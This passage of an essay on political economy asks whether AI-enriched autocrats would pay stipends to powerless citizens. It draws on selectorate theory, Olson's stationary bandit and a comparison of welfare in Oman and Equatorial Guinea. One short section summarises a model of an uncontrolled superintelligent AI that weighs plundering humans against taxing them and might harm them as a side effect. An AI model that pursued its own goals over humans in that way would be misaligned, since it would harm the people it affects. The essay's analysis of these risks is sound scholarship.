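With 10 supporters, the same tenfold fall in price raises spending on public goods only from $10 to about $101 a head, because private goods for so few people are very cheap. A ruler with a coalition this small would spend most of the survival budget on public goods only if a unit cost less than $10.

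### Why stipends get nothing

The model does not include transfers to outsiders, and a ruler in it would have no reason to make them. A stipend for a farmer who has no influence over who rules does not make any supporter more willing to stay loyal. A ruler who wants to spend as little as possible on staying in power will not pay it, whether revenue is $100 billion or $10 trillion.

In some variations of the model, the ruler has reason to benefit more people. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that, under slightly different rules for removing a ruler, the ruler would pay more than W supporters, so that a rival would need to turn several of them at once. The extra payments would still go to people with influence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add the threat of revolt in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. This gives the ruler a reason to consider everyone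 else, but still only through public goods.

A ruler might have a reason to keep outsiders poor. Smith told the Carnegie Council audience that from a ruler's point of view, "It's much better to tax heavily and choose who eats" than to let people feed themselves from a bigger pie. Supporters are loyal partly because life outside the coalition is much worse. If everyone had a comfortable stipend, losing a place in the coalition would be less frightening, and the ruler would have to pay supporters more to keep them loyal.

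Suppose the ruler in the illustration, with 1,000 supporters and $10 trillion, starts paying every outsider $20,000 a year, and supporters expect any later ruler to do the same. A supporter who loses a place now has the stipend to fall back on as well as the public goods, so the ruler must spend about $2.9 billion more to keep supporters loyal. That adds 1.5 percent to the $200 billion cost of the stipends. At this level of wealth, the damage to loyalty is a weak reason for refusing to pay them, because $20,000 is still tiny compared with the $108 million a supporter receives.

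### What the surplus can pay for

In the illustration, about 99 percent of revenue remains after the ruler pays what it takes to stay in power. The argument that the ruler could afford stipends depends on this money, since stipends of $20,000 would take only about 2 percent of it. The 1,000 supporters would be paid the same as before, apart from the small increase just described.

In the base model, giving away the surplus (the part of R that supporters do not get) does not help a rival, because the challenger's best offer is already all of R. The ruler is equally secure whether the surplus goes to stipends or palaces.

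The figure of 99 percent depends on convenient assumptions. In the illustration, when revenue is $100 billion, a challenger could offer each supporter about $91 million this year, but supporters turn this down for $1.08 million a year because of the square roots and because nobody in the model can save. A real general could put the $91 million in a foreign bank and live on the interest. If supporters cared only about the discounted total of the money they received, the ruler would have to spend about 10 percent of revenue on them. They would also want only private goods, so outsiders would get nothing. If the square roots stayed but next year mattered only half as much as this year, the ruler would have to spend 27 percent, and public goods spending would reach almost $25,000 a head at the higher revenue.

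These changes greatly alter how much outsiders get from the ruler's survival spending, so the particular amounts are not reliable. They have less effect on the affordability case, because even a ruler who spent 27 percent of $10 trillion on survival would have more than $7 trillion left.

The base model determines how large the surplus is but not what happens to it. It assumes that rulers value holding office and every dollar they keep. A ruler who fit this assumption exactly would never pay a stipend voluntarily. But the theorists introduced it to explain how rulers keep power, and they have not shown that rulers want money without limit. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect rulers with small coalitions to siphon off much of any free resources and spend most of the rest on private rewards. Testing whether real rulers behave this way requires evidence on what they do with spare money.

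A cautious ruler has one reason to hold on to the surplus. No ruler loses power in the base model, but in real life oil prices crash, banks fail and rivals find foreign backers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a ruler might keep a reserve to buy off cronies in a crisis, and the 2008 article treats a ruler's discretionary money as a measure of how safe the ruler is. Stipends worth 2 percent of the surplus would barely reduce such a reserve. If the surplus were much smaller, or the stipends took half of it, a nervous ruler might see generosity as dangerous.

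### The rule against paying the people first

*The Dictator's Handbook* gives rulers five rules, and Farnam Street (2017) summarises the last as "Don't take money out of your supporters' pockets to make the people's lives better." The reason is that hungry people make poor revolutionaries, while disgruntled cronies can remove a ruler. In the Carnegie Council talk, Smith gave the example of Julius Caesar, who he said tried to lighten ordinary Romans' debts and was killed by the friends who held those debts.

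The rule covers only generosity that supporters pay for, so it does not predict that autocrats will never be generous. Caesar's reform took money from people who could kill him, whereas a ruler who paid stipends from a $9.88 trillion surplus would take nothing from anyone whose support mattered. This distinction may not matter much for poor autocrats, who have few ways to help the public without hurting someone powerful, but it would matter much more under AI abundance.

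Another of Smith's examples suggests that rulers may be callous even when they would lose little by being kind. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, he said, the ruling general, Than Shwe, took foreign aid and resold it abroad, and had the army drive survivors out of the monasteries and schools where they were sheltering. Than Shwe would have lost the proceeds by letting the aid through, but Smith did not suggest that the other generals would have removed him for it. Smith said Than Shwe also feared that people who gathered in shelters would organise against him. So the case is better evidence about greed and fear than about what a ruler must do to keep the coalition happy.

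### Rulers who mean well

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues wrote in 2001 that civic-mindedness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful public policy. They argued that leaders who depend on millions of people must provide public goods whether they care about the public or not, and that a kind ruler with a small coalition who favours good policy over paying supporters is likely to lose to a challenger. They added that the few autocrats who concentrate on public goods tend to have shorter careers than those who rely on corruption.

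This is a serious objection to hoping for a kind autocrat in a poor country, where schools and bribes compete for the same money. It is weaker when the surplus is large, because the ruler can afford both.

At the 2022 Harvard event whose transcript Growth Lab published, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith divided rulers with plenty of spare money into those who steal it, those who are civic-minded and have good ideas, and those who are civic-minded but have bad ideas. They counted Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China among those with good ideas, and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana among those with bad ones. They complained that people remember the successes, decide that dictatorship is not so bad, and forget the other rulers.

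Bad ideas would matter less in a ruler who only wanted to send out money. Nkrumah had to choose an economic strategy, and good intentions could not make a bad strategy work. Paying 10 million people the same amount each month requires a list of names and a working bank. AI abundance would therefore reduce the need for a competent ruler, but the ruler would still have to be willing to pay.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's favourite evidence that institutions matter more than character is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium until 1909 and also ruled the Congo Free State for part of his reign. In Belgium he depended on a fairly large coalition in a multiparty system, and his reign brought laws that protected women and restricted child labour. In the Congo he depended on a force led by about 200 Europeans, who could do whatever they liked as long as they sent him enough money from ivory and later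 rubber. The force mutilated and murdered people on a vast scale. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that Leopold's character and upbringing can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both places, and that he ruled differently because he depended on different people.

Leopold's rule in Belgium and the Congo differed in more than coalition size. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where a parliament passed the laws, so other people may have been mostly responsible for the kinder treatment of Belgians. The Congolese were also foreigners to him, and he wanted their forced labour. Still, the comparison shows that a ruler's good conduct towards people with political power may be a poor guide to how the same ruler would treat people without it. This is a problem for anyone who judges a future ruler by how they behaved while voters, courts or shareholders could still restrain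 them.

A ruler's public spirit also seems to stop where it threatens the ruler's own position. At the Harvard event, the speakers described a student who tried to prove them wrong by finding leaders who had given up power willingly. Out of hundreds, he found four who had left office without obvious pressure, and at least two of those had moved on to other very powerful jobs. This comes from a master's thesis described from memory, so the exact count deserves little weight. Still, the finding fits the theory's main assumption. It suggests that outsiders could hope for a ruler to be generous with spare money but should not expect the ruler to risk losing power for them.

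## The view that rulers provide only for people they need or fear

Many rulers who were neither kind nor elected have paid for roads, schools and clinics. One explanation is that they wanted people's work or worried about people's anger. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays on AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states and companies care about people because people bring in money and because they can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening the regime. If machines did the work and protected the ruler, both reasons would weaken, and ordinary people would have to rely on the ruler's goodwill.

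The base model of selectorate theory leaves out both reasons because it treats revenue as fixed and lets only members of the selectorate remove the ruler.

### People as a source of income

The economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* why a purely selfish ruler might still look after people. In the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. Olson argued that roving bandits take everything and move on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down can collect more by keeping other thieves out and taking only part of each year's harvest, because farmers who know they can keep the rest will plant and save.

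Olson called the ruler's stake in the country's output an "encompassing interest", and its strength depends on the share the ruler collects. A ruler who receives a third of any rise in national income will spend on public goods until the last dollar raises national income by three dollars, because at that point the ruler only just gets the dollar back. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) sets out the argument formally.

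Suppose the ruler of the imaginary country of 10 million collects a third of national income and is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on schools. If the schools would eventually add $4 billion to national income, the ruler would collect $1.33 billion and would build them. If they would add only $2 billion, the country would still gain, but the ruler would lose $333 million and would not build them. If AI did most of the work, the same schools might add only $100 million, and the ruler would get back $33 million of the $1 billion.

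Being needed by a ruler has not always protected people. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that settled bandits act like profit-maximising businesses, citing Stalin and Mao. Both depended on peasants' harvests, and millions of peasants starved under each of them. Olson's theory allows for some of this. He thought autocrats harmed their people most through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and that a ruler who expects to lose power soon has reason to seize whatever is available. So people may have less to lose when rulers stop needing them than the rancher comparison suggests.

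### When machines bring in the income

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" to mean that powerful organisations would lose their incentive to invest in people once AI could do people's work. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Governments fund schools, courts and safety nets partly because these make people more productive, which raises tax revenue. Silicon Valley companies give engineers free meals and laundry because a competitor might otherwise hire them. Governments and companies would lose these reasons to spend on people whose work they no longer needed.

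One objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs. Parents may prefer a human teacher, for instance. Drago and Laine reply that someone must still pay the teacher. If the state gains nothing from funding schools and parents have no wages, parents may want human teachers and still not get them.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide shares as large as oil does in those countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norwegians live very well, which Drago and Laine credit to the strong democracy and capable civil service that Norway had before it found oil. So their argument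 is mainly a warning about countries where people could not remove a government that stopped looking after them.

Proponents of this view expect AI to weaken rulers' reasons to provide for their people more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. Oil states also need people to staff their ministries and armies, but AI and robots could eventually do those jobs too.

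Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the state. Governments have depended on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, which encouraged them to fund schools and extend political rights. They think this dependence helped turn even autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. They also warn about relying on the state to share out AI wealth. Governments need the cooperation of the citizens whose taxes fund them, but that dependence would reverse if citizens lived on government payments. A stipend could therefore make people comfortable while giving the ruler more control over them.

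A ruler with an AI economy would still have an encompassing interest in the machines' output. The ruler would want a reliable electricity grid, flood defences around the data centres and protection from sabotage, and residents would benefit from some of this. But that interest would not give the ruler a reason to pay for a clinic or a pension.

An economic model of an all-powerful AI shows how much Olson's argument relies on people producing something useful. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI system that cares nothing for humans, has no rivals and can take whatever it likes. It can seize everything now, which is worth S, and get only s in each later period because people then have little reason to produce. Or it can tax them and receive T in every period. It prefers to tax if

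δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is again the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, it taxes people as long as it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. So even a ruler with total power and no goodwill might choose not to plunder.

But this holds only if people produce something the ruler wants. Thompson defends that assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything might leave simple jobs to them and save its computing power for harder problems. Those jobs might not provide a decent living, though. If a robot could do a job for a dollar an hour, an employer who cared only about cost would pay a person no more than that. Thompson also concludes that an AI that needed nothing from humans would have little reason to steal from them, but might still do them great harm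 as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

### How a ruler responds to the threat of revolt

People whose work is worthless could still be dangerous, but bad treatment alone does not make them so. Olson pointed out that a person in a country of a million gets about a millionth of the benefit of overthrowing an autocrat but bears the full risk of taking part. Most people therefore wait for others to act, and autocrats have survived while inflicting terrible suffering. A ruler has more to fear from people who can organise.

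Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added this to selectorate theory. In their extended model, some public goods also help people to rebel. Someone who would gladly join a protest in the next town cannot do so if she never hears about it or has no way to get there. They call a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication coordination goods, because they help people act together. If g is the amount of public goods and r(g) is the chance that a revolt succeeds, which rises with g, people rebel when

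r(g) × (value of life after a successful revolt − value of life now) > k

where k is the cost of taking part. More public goods make a revolt more likely to succeed, but they also make life under the present ruler better and so reduce what people would gain from one.

The ruler can therefore prevent a revolt by buying people off with more public goods or by restricting the goods that help them organise. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, a ruler with fewer than 39 essential supporters provides less than 233 units of public goods, and people are too poorly organised to win. A ruler with more than 662 supporters provides over 465 units, and people are satisfied enough not to rebel. Between 39 and 662 supporters, people would have enough public goods to organise but not enough to be content, so the ruler either cuts provision to 233 units or raises it to 465. Rulers in this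 range with up to 494 supporters prefer to cut it. These figures come from the example's assumptions and do not describe any real country.

Suppression is cheaper for a ruler with a small coalition. It takes the free press and other public goods away from supporters too, so the ruler has to compensate them with private goods, which costs little if there are only a few of them. The shift towards private goods also strengthens the loyalty norm. Buying off the public weakens that norm and can help people organise another revolt, which may force the ruler to make further concessions.

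Free resources also make suppression cheaper, because the damage it does to the economy takes a smaller share of the ruler's revenue. Suppose the ruler of the imaginary country restricts the press, messaging and travel, and people pay a fifth less tax as a result. Before AI, when all $100 billion of revenue came from taxing people, the ruler would lose a fifth of it. If AI had raised revenue to $10 trillion and people still paid $100 billion of that, the ruler would lose 0.2 percent.

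Free resources also make revolt more attractive, because a more democratic government would spend more of them on the public. In the model, a small-coalition ruler with more free resources therefore has to suppress coordination goods further to prevent a revolt.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They measured coordination goods using civil liberties ratings, the number of radios per person, large general strikes and whether governments reported their tax revenue. In countries with the smallest coalitions and rising unrest, extra oil income or aid worth 10 percent of national output was followed five years later by a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in this measure. They found no significant effect in countries with the largest coalitions. But they call their measure of revolutionary threat primitive. Oil income was also associated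 with fewer coordination goods where unrest was falling, which the theory did not predict, so oil may reduce these freedoms for reasons other than fear of revolt.

In a separate analysis of how long leaders stay in office, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation over three years) increased a small-coalition leader's risk of losing power by about 20 to 30 percent. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of national output roughly halved that risk. Neither had a clear effect on leaders with the largest coalitions. Autocrats therefore seem to have good reason to fear unrest, and non-tax revenue seems to protect them. The evidence on particular sources of revenue is weaker. Extra oil worth 10 percent of output reduced the risk by only about 20 percent, and the effect was not statistically significant once the analysis included aid.

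A ruler can suppress opposition without cutting welfare. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that public health makes people more productive but does little to help them organise. Their model has only one kind of public good, so its ruler cannot cut some public goods while increasing others, but a real ruler can close newspapers while building hospitals. The ruler could also pay stipends, and people might then meet the material standard for a tolerable life while having very little freedom. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person but very different public services, so free resources alone do not determine whether a ruler provides welfare.

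### Whether AI would end the threat of revolt

Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt has helped people in some autocracies. They cite research finding that it led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. But they give three reasons to doubt that fear of revolt would do the same under advanced AI.

A ruler who builds clinics only to prevent riots still gains nothing from having a healthy population. This may not matter to a patient, who gets treated either way. But the ruler would have reason to favour the people most likely to cause trouble, who might not be those most in need, and could stop paying once the danger had passed.

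A ruler can also reverse concessions and go back to repression. Stipends are easier to take back than rights, because a stipend does little to help people resist its removal, while a free press and the right to meet help them organise against a ruler who tries to remove those freedoms. A ruler who expects to renege therefore has a reason to offer money instead of rights. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which rich elites facing revolution may extend democracy to make their promise to share wealth credible. A ruler who refuses to share power has no comparable way to make the promise of a stipend credible.

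The most serious of the three reasons is that AI might make revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine think that states could spot nearly every major threat to their power and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat armed uprisings. They draw on *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which warns that AI could create a "despotic Leviathan", a state with such powers of surveillance and control that society cannot restrain it. Kulveit and colleagues add that human police and soldiers give the public some protection. Individual soldiers can refuse to fire, and a government that badly mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks having them stand aside or turn against it. A ruler with automated forces would have much less reason to worry about either.

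In the revolt model, these technologies reduce r, the chance of success, and raise k, the cost of taking part. But AI abundance would also increase the gain from a successful revolt. With the square-root preferences used earlier, making all goods a hundred times more plentiful makes that gain ten times as large. If k stayed the same, surveillance would only have to cut r to a tenth of its former level to cancel this out.

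Surveillance might not even protect a ruler from plots. Bullock and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, in which AI gives private groups so much power that the state cannot govern. They describe a government system that correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently. A ruler who knew about a plot could likewise fail to act in time, although this would be less likely if AI handled the response as well as the detection.

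The ruler might also pay stipends to guard against a very small risk of being overthrown. In the illustration with 1,000 supporters and $10 trillion in revenue, the ruler keeps $9.88 trillion a year after paying for public goods and supporters. If the ruler values next year 90 percent as much as this year, staying in power permanently is worth about ten years of that surplus, or $99 trillion. Paying everyone $20,000 costs $200 billion a year. The stipends would be worth paying if they reduced the yearly chance of being overthrown by about 0.2 percentage points.

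The revolt argument for stipends could therefore hold even if revolt became very unlikely, but only if stipends reduced the risk more than other uses of the same money. If $200 billion worth of drones reduced it more, the ruler would buy drones instead. Once the chance of a successful revolt was practically zero, neither would be worth paying for as protection against revolt.

### Whether a ruler with no need and no fear would neglect people

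A ruler who no longer needs educated workers gains nothing from schools, but has no new reason to close them and may not mind paying for them when they cost a tiny share of revenue. Governments sometimes give to people they neither need nor fear, as with foreign aid, although some aid is meant to buy influence or serve other interests. So the claim that rulers provide only for people they need or fear is exaggerated, but aid also shows how little they may give to others.

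A secure ruler would also have less reason to repress people, as 80,000 Hours points out. In the revolt model, repression reduces output. If drones made revolt hopeless no matter what people read or whom they met, the ruler would lose some output and gain nothing by suppressing coordination goods. The ruler could let the newspapers reopen, though nothing would stop the ruler from closing them again. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

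But a ruler can neglect people without wishing them harm. Hospitals need staff, medicines and repairs every year. If nobody with power cares whether hospitals get these, they can deteriorate without anyone deciding to close them.

People whom the ruler ignored might be able to support themselves if they kept their land, water and tools, by growing food, building houses and trading with one another. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic. They think most people would be unable to support themselves without economic power. Much would depend on whether people could keep their property. Olson noted that an autocrat's promise to respect property is never fully credible, because no judge can overrule the autocrat.

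The ruler might have other uses for that property. Drago and Laine suggest that powerful people might want to colonise Mars, excavate the oceans or spend vast sums on their own security. They add that states compete, so a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

The calculation that $20,000 stipends would take only 2 percent of revenue leaves out what the ruler could earn from the land and energy that people use. If machines could earn the ruler $30,000 a year from each resident's share, letting 10 million people stay would cost $300 billion a year in lost revenue. Adding the stipends would bring the total to $500 billion, or about 5 percent of revenue. If each share could earn $500,000, the total would be 52 percent. A ruler willing to give up no more than 2 percent of revenue for outsiders would not leave them all their land even in the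 cheaper case, let alone pay them a stipend.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme outcome. He argues that economic and political elites would have no incentive to support a basic income, might cut themselves off in "isolated palace households", and might eventually see no reason for the masses to exist once machines could supply what elites wanted more efficiently. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. Efficiency explains why elites would stop employing people, but getting rid of them would take effort and require another motive, such as hatred or a desire for the land and energy they were using.

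## Why some oil-rich autocracies built welfare states and others did not

Oil states are the closest existing cases to a ruler made rich by AI, because their governments receive so much in free resources. Rentier state theory, which grew mostly out of research on the Middle East, predicts that rulers will use oil money to keep the population content, while formal models such as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's predict that a small elite will keep most of the money and neglect everyone else. Some oil states fit each prediction, and Eibl and Hertog (2023) tried to explain why in *From Rents to Welfare*.

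### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog begin with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, where natural resources brought in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman and President Teodoro Obiang ruled Equatorial Guinea throughout that period. Both were autocrats who came to power in the 1970s, when their countries were desperately poor.

Child survival has differed greatly between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The table shows deaths before age five per 1,000 live births, from UNICEF's *Oman* and *Equatorial Guinea*.

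| Year | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 39.4 | 176.7 |
| 2000 | 16.5 | 154.5 |
| 2010 | 11.7 | 109.4 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 68.0 |

In 2024, 3,727 children under five died in Equatorial Guinea. At Oman's death rate, about 3,200 of them would have lived. Roughly a third of Equatorial Guinea's people lack a basic supply of drinking water. Of its infants, 78 percent receive the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, compared with the 99 percent a World Bank brief reports for Oman.

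Eibl and Hertog's figures make the gap look a little wider than UNICEF's do. They report that child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. But their Omani figures seem to count only deaths in the first year of life, since FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* gives 156.9 for 1971, while their 2010 figure for Equatorial Guinea matches UNICEF's for deaths before age five. UNICEF's series counts deaths before age five in both countries and still shows a more than ninefold difference in 2010.

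Equatorial Guinea's death rate has since fallen to less than half its 2000 level. But in 2010 the rate was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, where most governments had far less money per person. Eibl and Hertog write that Obiang's small entourage monopolises the country's wealth and that the state hardly exists outside the security services.

The argument that rulers will be generous when generosity costs them little fits Oman, and selectorate theory fits Equatorial Guinea. Neither explains why the two countries differ, because both rulers could afford a welfare state and neither had to win a fair election.

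Eibl and Hertog say that the Gulf oil monarchies in general have been quite successful at providing basic public services. UNICEF's *Children in Oman* describes a high-income country with universal access to health care and education. In *Position*, an argument for taxing the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write of the oil states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty", which is wrong about Oman and Saudi Arabia.

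Government pay alone would lift the average Omani or Saudi citizen well above extreme poverty. *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries* (Ali and Elbadawi 2012) puts it at about $2,100 a year per Omani citizen and $3,900 per Saudi citizen between 2000 and 2007, adjusted for local prices. Averaged over all citizens, including children, that is $5.75 and $10.70 a day before any other income or free services, compared with the extreme poverty line of $2.15 a day used earlier. These averages can hide poor families and leave out foreign workers, but they make it very unlikely that most citizens were destitute.

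The mistake matters because Irwin and colleagues use these countries to show that governments neglect people whose labour they do not need. Equatorial Guinea, or Oman before 1970, would have been a better example.

### How Oman changed course

Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, took the throne in 1932 and imposed decades of austerity, as Military Strategy Magazine recounts. Thousands of Omanis, mainly young men, left to find work elsewhere in the Gulf. Said banned them from returning, and many drifted into radical politics. In 1970 Oman had three primary schools with 900 pupils, all boys, and no secondary schools. It had one hospital and 10 kilometres of paved road, according to *Without Sultan Qaboos We Would Be Yemen*, a study of Omani politics.

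Oil income began arriving in the mid-1960s and at first changed very little. The 1968 budget allocated 75 percent of spending to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. Said was determined to avoid debt, but he also thought schools were dangerous. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats, whose government protected Oman and advised him. His reasoning resembled the logic of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model of revolt.

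An armed rebellion began in 1965 in Dhofar, in southern Oman. The rebels complained mainly that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew and living standards rose in neighbouring countries. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country and other Gulf sheikhdoms. A second group formed in 1969 and recruited discontented young people outside Dhofar. That December the British consul general doubted that Sultan Said could stay in power beyond 1971, and deplored his refusal to provide hospitals and schools that might improve his standing with the young.

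In 1970 the second group attacked the armed forces in the Omani heartland. That July, Qaboos deposed his father with British backing. Within days he ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies. Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials in 1971 and rose another 70 percent in 1972, when more than 40 percent of it went to development projects, including schools and hospitals. The number of pupils rose from under 1,000 to 10,000 in about six months. By 1973 Oman had 68 schools, and the number of clinics had risen from 13 to 29.

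Qaboos kept spending on the army as well. By 1975 the budget had passed 500 million rials, and 45 percent of it went to defence and security. He also offered generous terms to rebels who changed sides. By 1976 the government had defeated the rebellion in Dhofar and suppressed the underground networks elsewhere. The government kept paying for schools and clinics after the threat had gone. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme judged that Oman had made the fastest progress in human development of any country since 1970.

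Said had both oil money and a rebellion for about five years and responded with soldiers, so a ruler's fear alone does not explain generous spending. His interior minister was telling British diplomats in 1968 that the country needed much faster development, and his son and the British eventually decided that Said was the problem. In the terms of selectorate theory, members of the winning coalition wanted the ruler to spend money on people outside it because they expected to lose everything in a revolution, a preference that the basic model does not allow for.

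Qaboos also had little surplus to spend on the new services. The whole budget, including defence, came to 92 percent of government revenue in 1971, and development projects took a large part of the next year's budget. He seems to have treated schools and clinics as part of what he had to do to stay in power, so his case is weak evidence of what he would have given away if he had felt safe.

Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that British influence makes Oman unusual, but argue that Qaboos himself kept asking for development projects after the British protectorate ended in 1971. They add that British diplomats had complained about his father in their confidential reports and would probably have complained about Qaboos too if he had been reluctant. This is reasonable, but the diplomats had helped install him and may have been inclined to think well of him. Iran also sent military help, but only from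 late 1972, after Qaboos had made the main decisions on welfare.

Other Gulf monarchies followed a similar course. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Zayed replaced his thrifty brother in 1966 and began spending the emirate's oil money on development. Eibl and Hertog find that waves of opposition pushed rulers to expand welfare even where there was no colonial power and no palace coup. But every oil monarchy in Arabia eventually faced such a wave, so Eibl and Hertog looked for comparisons outside the region.

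### A test on other countries

Eibl and Hertog measured threat with ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that scores political conditions in each country every year. They used its 0-to-4 scale for the activity of anti-system movements, which have a mass base, want to change the political system fundamentally and operate outside normal electoral competition. They counted a country as threatened from the first year it scored 3, the rating for a substantial threat to the regime.

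Eibl and Hertog distinguished movements that wanted to take over the central government, whether leftist, rightist or religious, from movements that wanted independence or autonomy for one region. Movements seeking national power compete with the ruler for support across the country, and better clinics can win some of that support back. Better clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state, and governments usually treat separatism as a military problem. Eibl and Hertog therefore expected welfare to improve consistently only where a movement seeking national power threatened an oil-rich government, meaning one that consistently earned at least $500 of oil income per person.

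To estimate the effect of a threat, they needed to know what would have happened without it. They used the generalised synthetic control method, which meant finding trends shared by the countries that faced no such threat, such as a long worldwide expansion of schooling, and measuring how closely each threatened country had followed those trends before its threat appeared. They then projected each threatened country forward along the same trends and compared the projection with what actually happened. If the projection put 30 percent of teenagers in secondary school and the real figure was 45 percent, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points.

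Eibl and Hertog required at least ten years of data from before the threat for each threatened country, and followed outcomes for 15 years after it began. The table gives the average effects reported in *From Rents to Welfare*, with the number of threatened countries in brackets. Enrolment effects are in percentage points. Equal access is another V-Dem rating, which runs from 0, where 75 percent of people lack good basic care or schooling, to 4, where fewer than 5 percent do.

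| Outcome | Oil-rich, centre-seeking | Oil-poor, centre-seeking | Oil-rich, separatist | Oil-poor, separatist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary enrolment | +15.0 (9) | no clear effect (13) | no clear effect (4) | −5.5 (6) |
| Primary enrolment | +9.7 (7) | −5.9 (8) | −8.9 (3) | +11.5 (4) |
| Equal access to health care | +0.25 (14) | no clear effect (16) | no clear effect (5) | no clear effect (7) |
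| Equal access to education | +0.22 (16) | −0.09 (16) | +0.36 (5) | −0.12 (7) |

Only oil-rich countries with centre-seeking movements improved on all four measures. Their 15-point rise in secondary enrolment is large, but the gains in equal access are only about a quarter of a step on a five-step scale. The results for separatist movements come from very few countries and don't fully fit the theory, because equality of access to education rose more in oil-rich countries facing separatists than in those facing centre-seeking movements. Eibl and Hertog have least confidence in the primary school results, partly because many countries were already close to full enrolment.

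They checked the results with a difference-in-differences model, which compares changes in threatened countries with changes elsewhere. The model let the effect of a threat vary smoothly with oil income, and centre-seeking threats again improved secondary enrolment and equal access only at higher oil incomes. For a country with $8,000 of oil income per person, the coefficients imply that such a threat raises secondary enrolment by about 8 percentage points, a substantial gain but only about half the first estimate. The effect on primary enrolment was unclear.

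Money mattered as well as fear. Poor governments that faced similar movements did not consistently provide more welfare, which Eibl and Hertog attribute to the cost of paying for soldiers and clinics at once, whereas an oil-rich ruler can afford both. AI abundance would presumably loosen that constraint much more, and by the same logic a far weaker threat might be enough to make welfare worth paying for. Their study cannot show how weak, because it counted only threats that V-Dem had rated substantial.

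Repression increased after threats in all four groups of countries. In the rich countries, governments improved schooling and health care while treating opponents more harshly, so life got better by the material standard but worse by the freedom standard.

One limit of these results is that movements do not arise at random, and poor services or visible oil wealth may provoke them. Eibl and Hertog answer that threatened countries followed paths similar to their projections before the movements arose, and that if bad services cause rebellions, any later improvement has to overcome a poor starting trend. Still, something that coincided with a movement, such as a new ideology or a change in foreign backing, could explain some of the effect.

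The effect also seems to come from leftist movements, which were the most common type and the likeliest to demand redistribution. It did not appear when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from other minerals or foreign aid, although those sums were much smaller and therefore harder to study. The effect may therefore depend on what a ruler's opponents want and how large the free resources are.

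Eibl and Hertog also did not test a comparison that matters a great deal for AI, whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil, and they say their design cannot establish this. They do not trace Obiang's decisions as they trace those of the Omani court. Their theory suggests that he had no reason to fear a mass movement, but the contrast with Oman illustrates that explanation without proving it.

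### Whether oil helps people on average

Most statistical studies have asked the simpler question of whether countries with more oil have better or worse health and schooling. According to Eibl and Hertog, most find that oil makes them worse. Researchers have linked resource income to lower spending on health and education, more deaths among young children, faster spread of HIV and lower secondary enrolment.

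Many of these studies control for GDP per person, so they compare countries with similar average incomes. Eibl and Hertog, drawing on the political scientists Michael Herb and Jack Paine, explain how this alone could produce the bad result. Suppose a country has an income of $2,000 per person and 40 percent of its teenagers are in secondary school. It finds oil, income rises to $20,000 and enrolment rises to 60 percent. Another country reaches $20,000 over several generations by building factories and training workers, and has 90 percent enrolment. Comparing the two would suggest that oil lowers enrolment by 30 points, even though enrolment in the oil country rose by 20 points.

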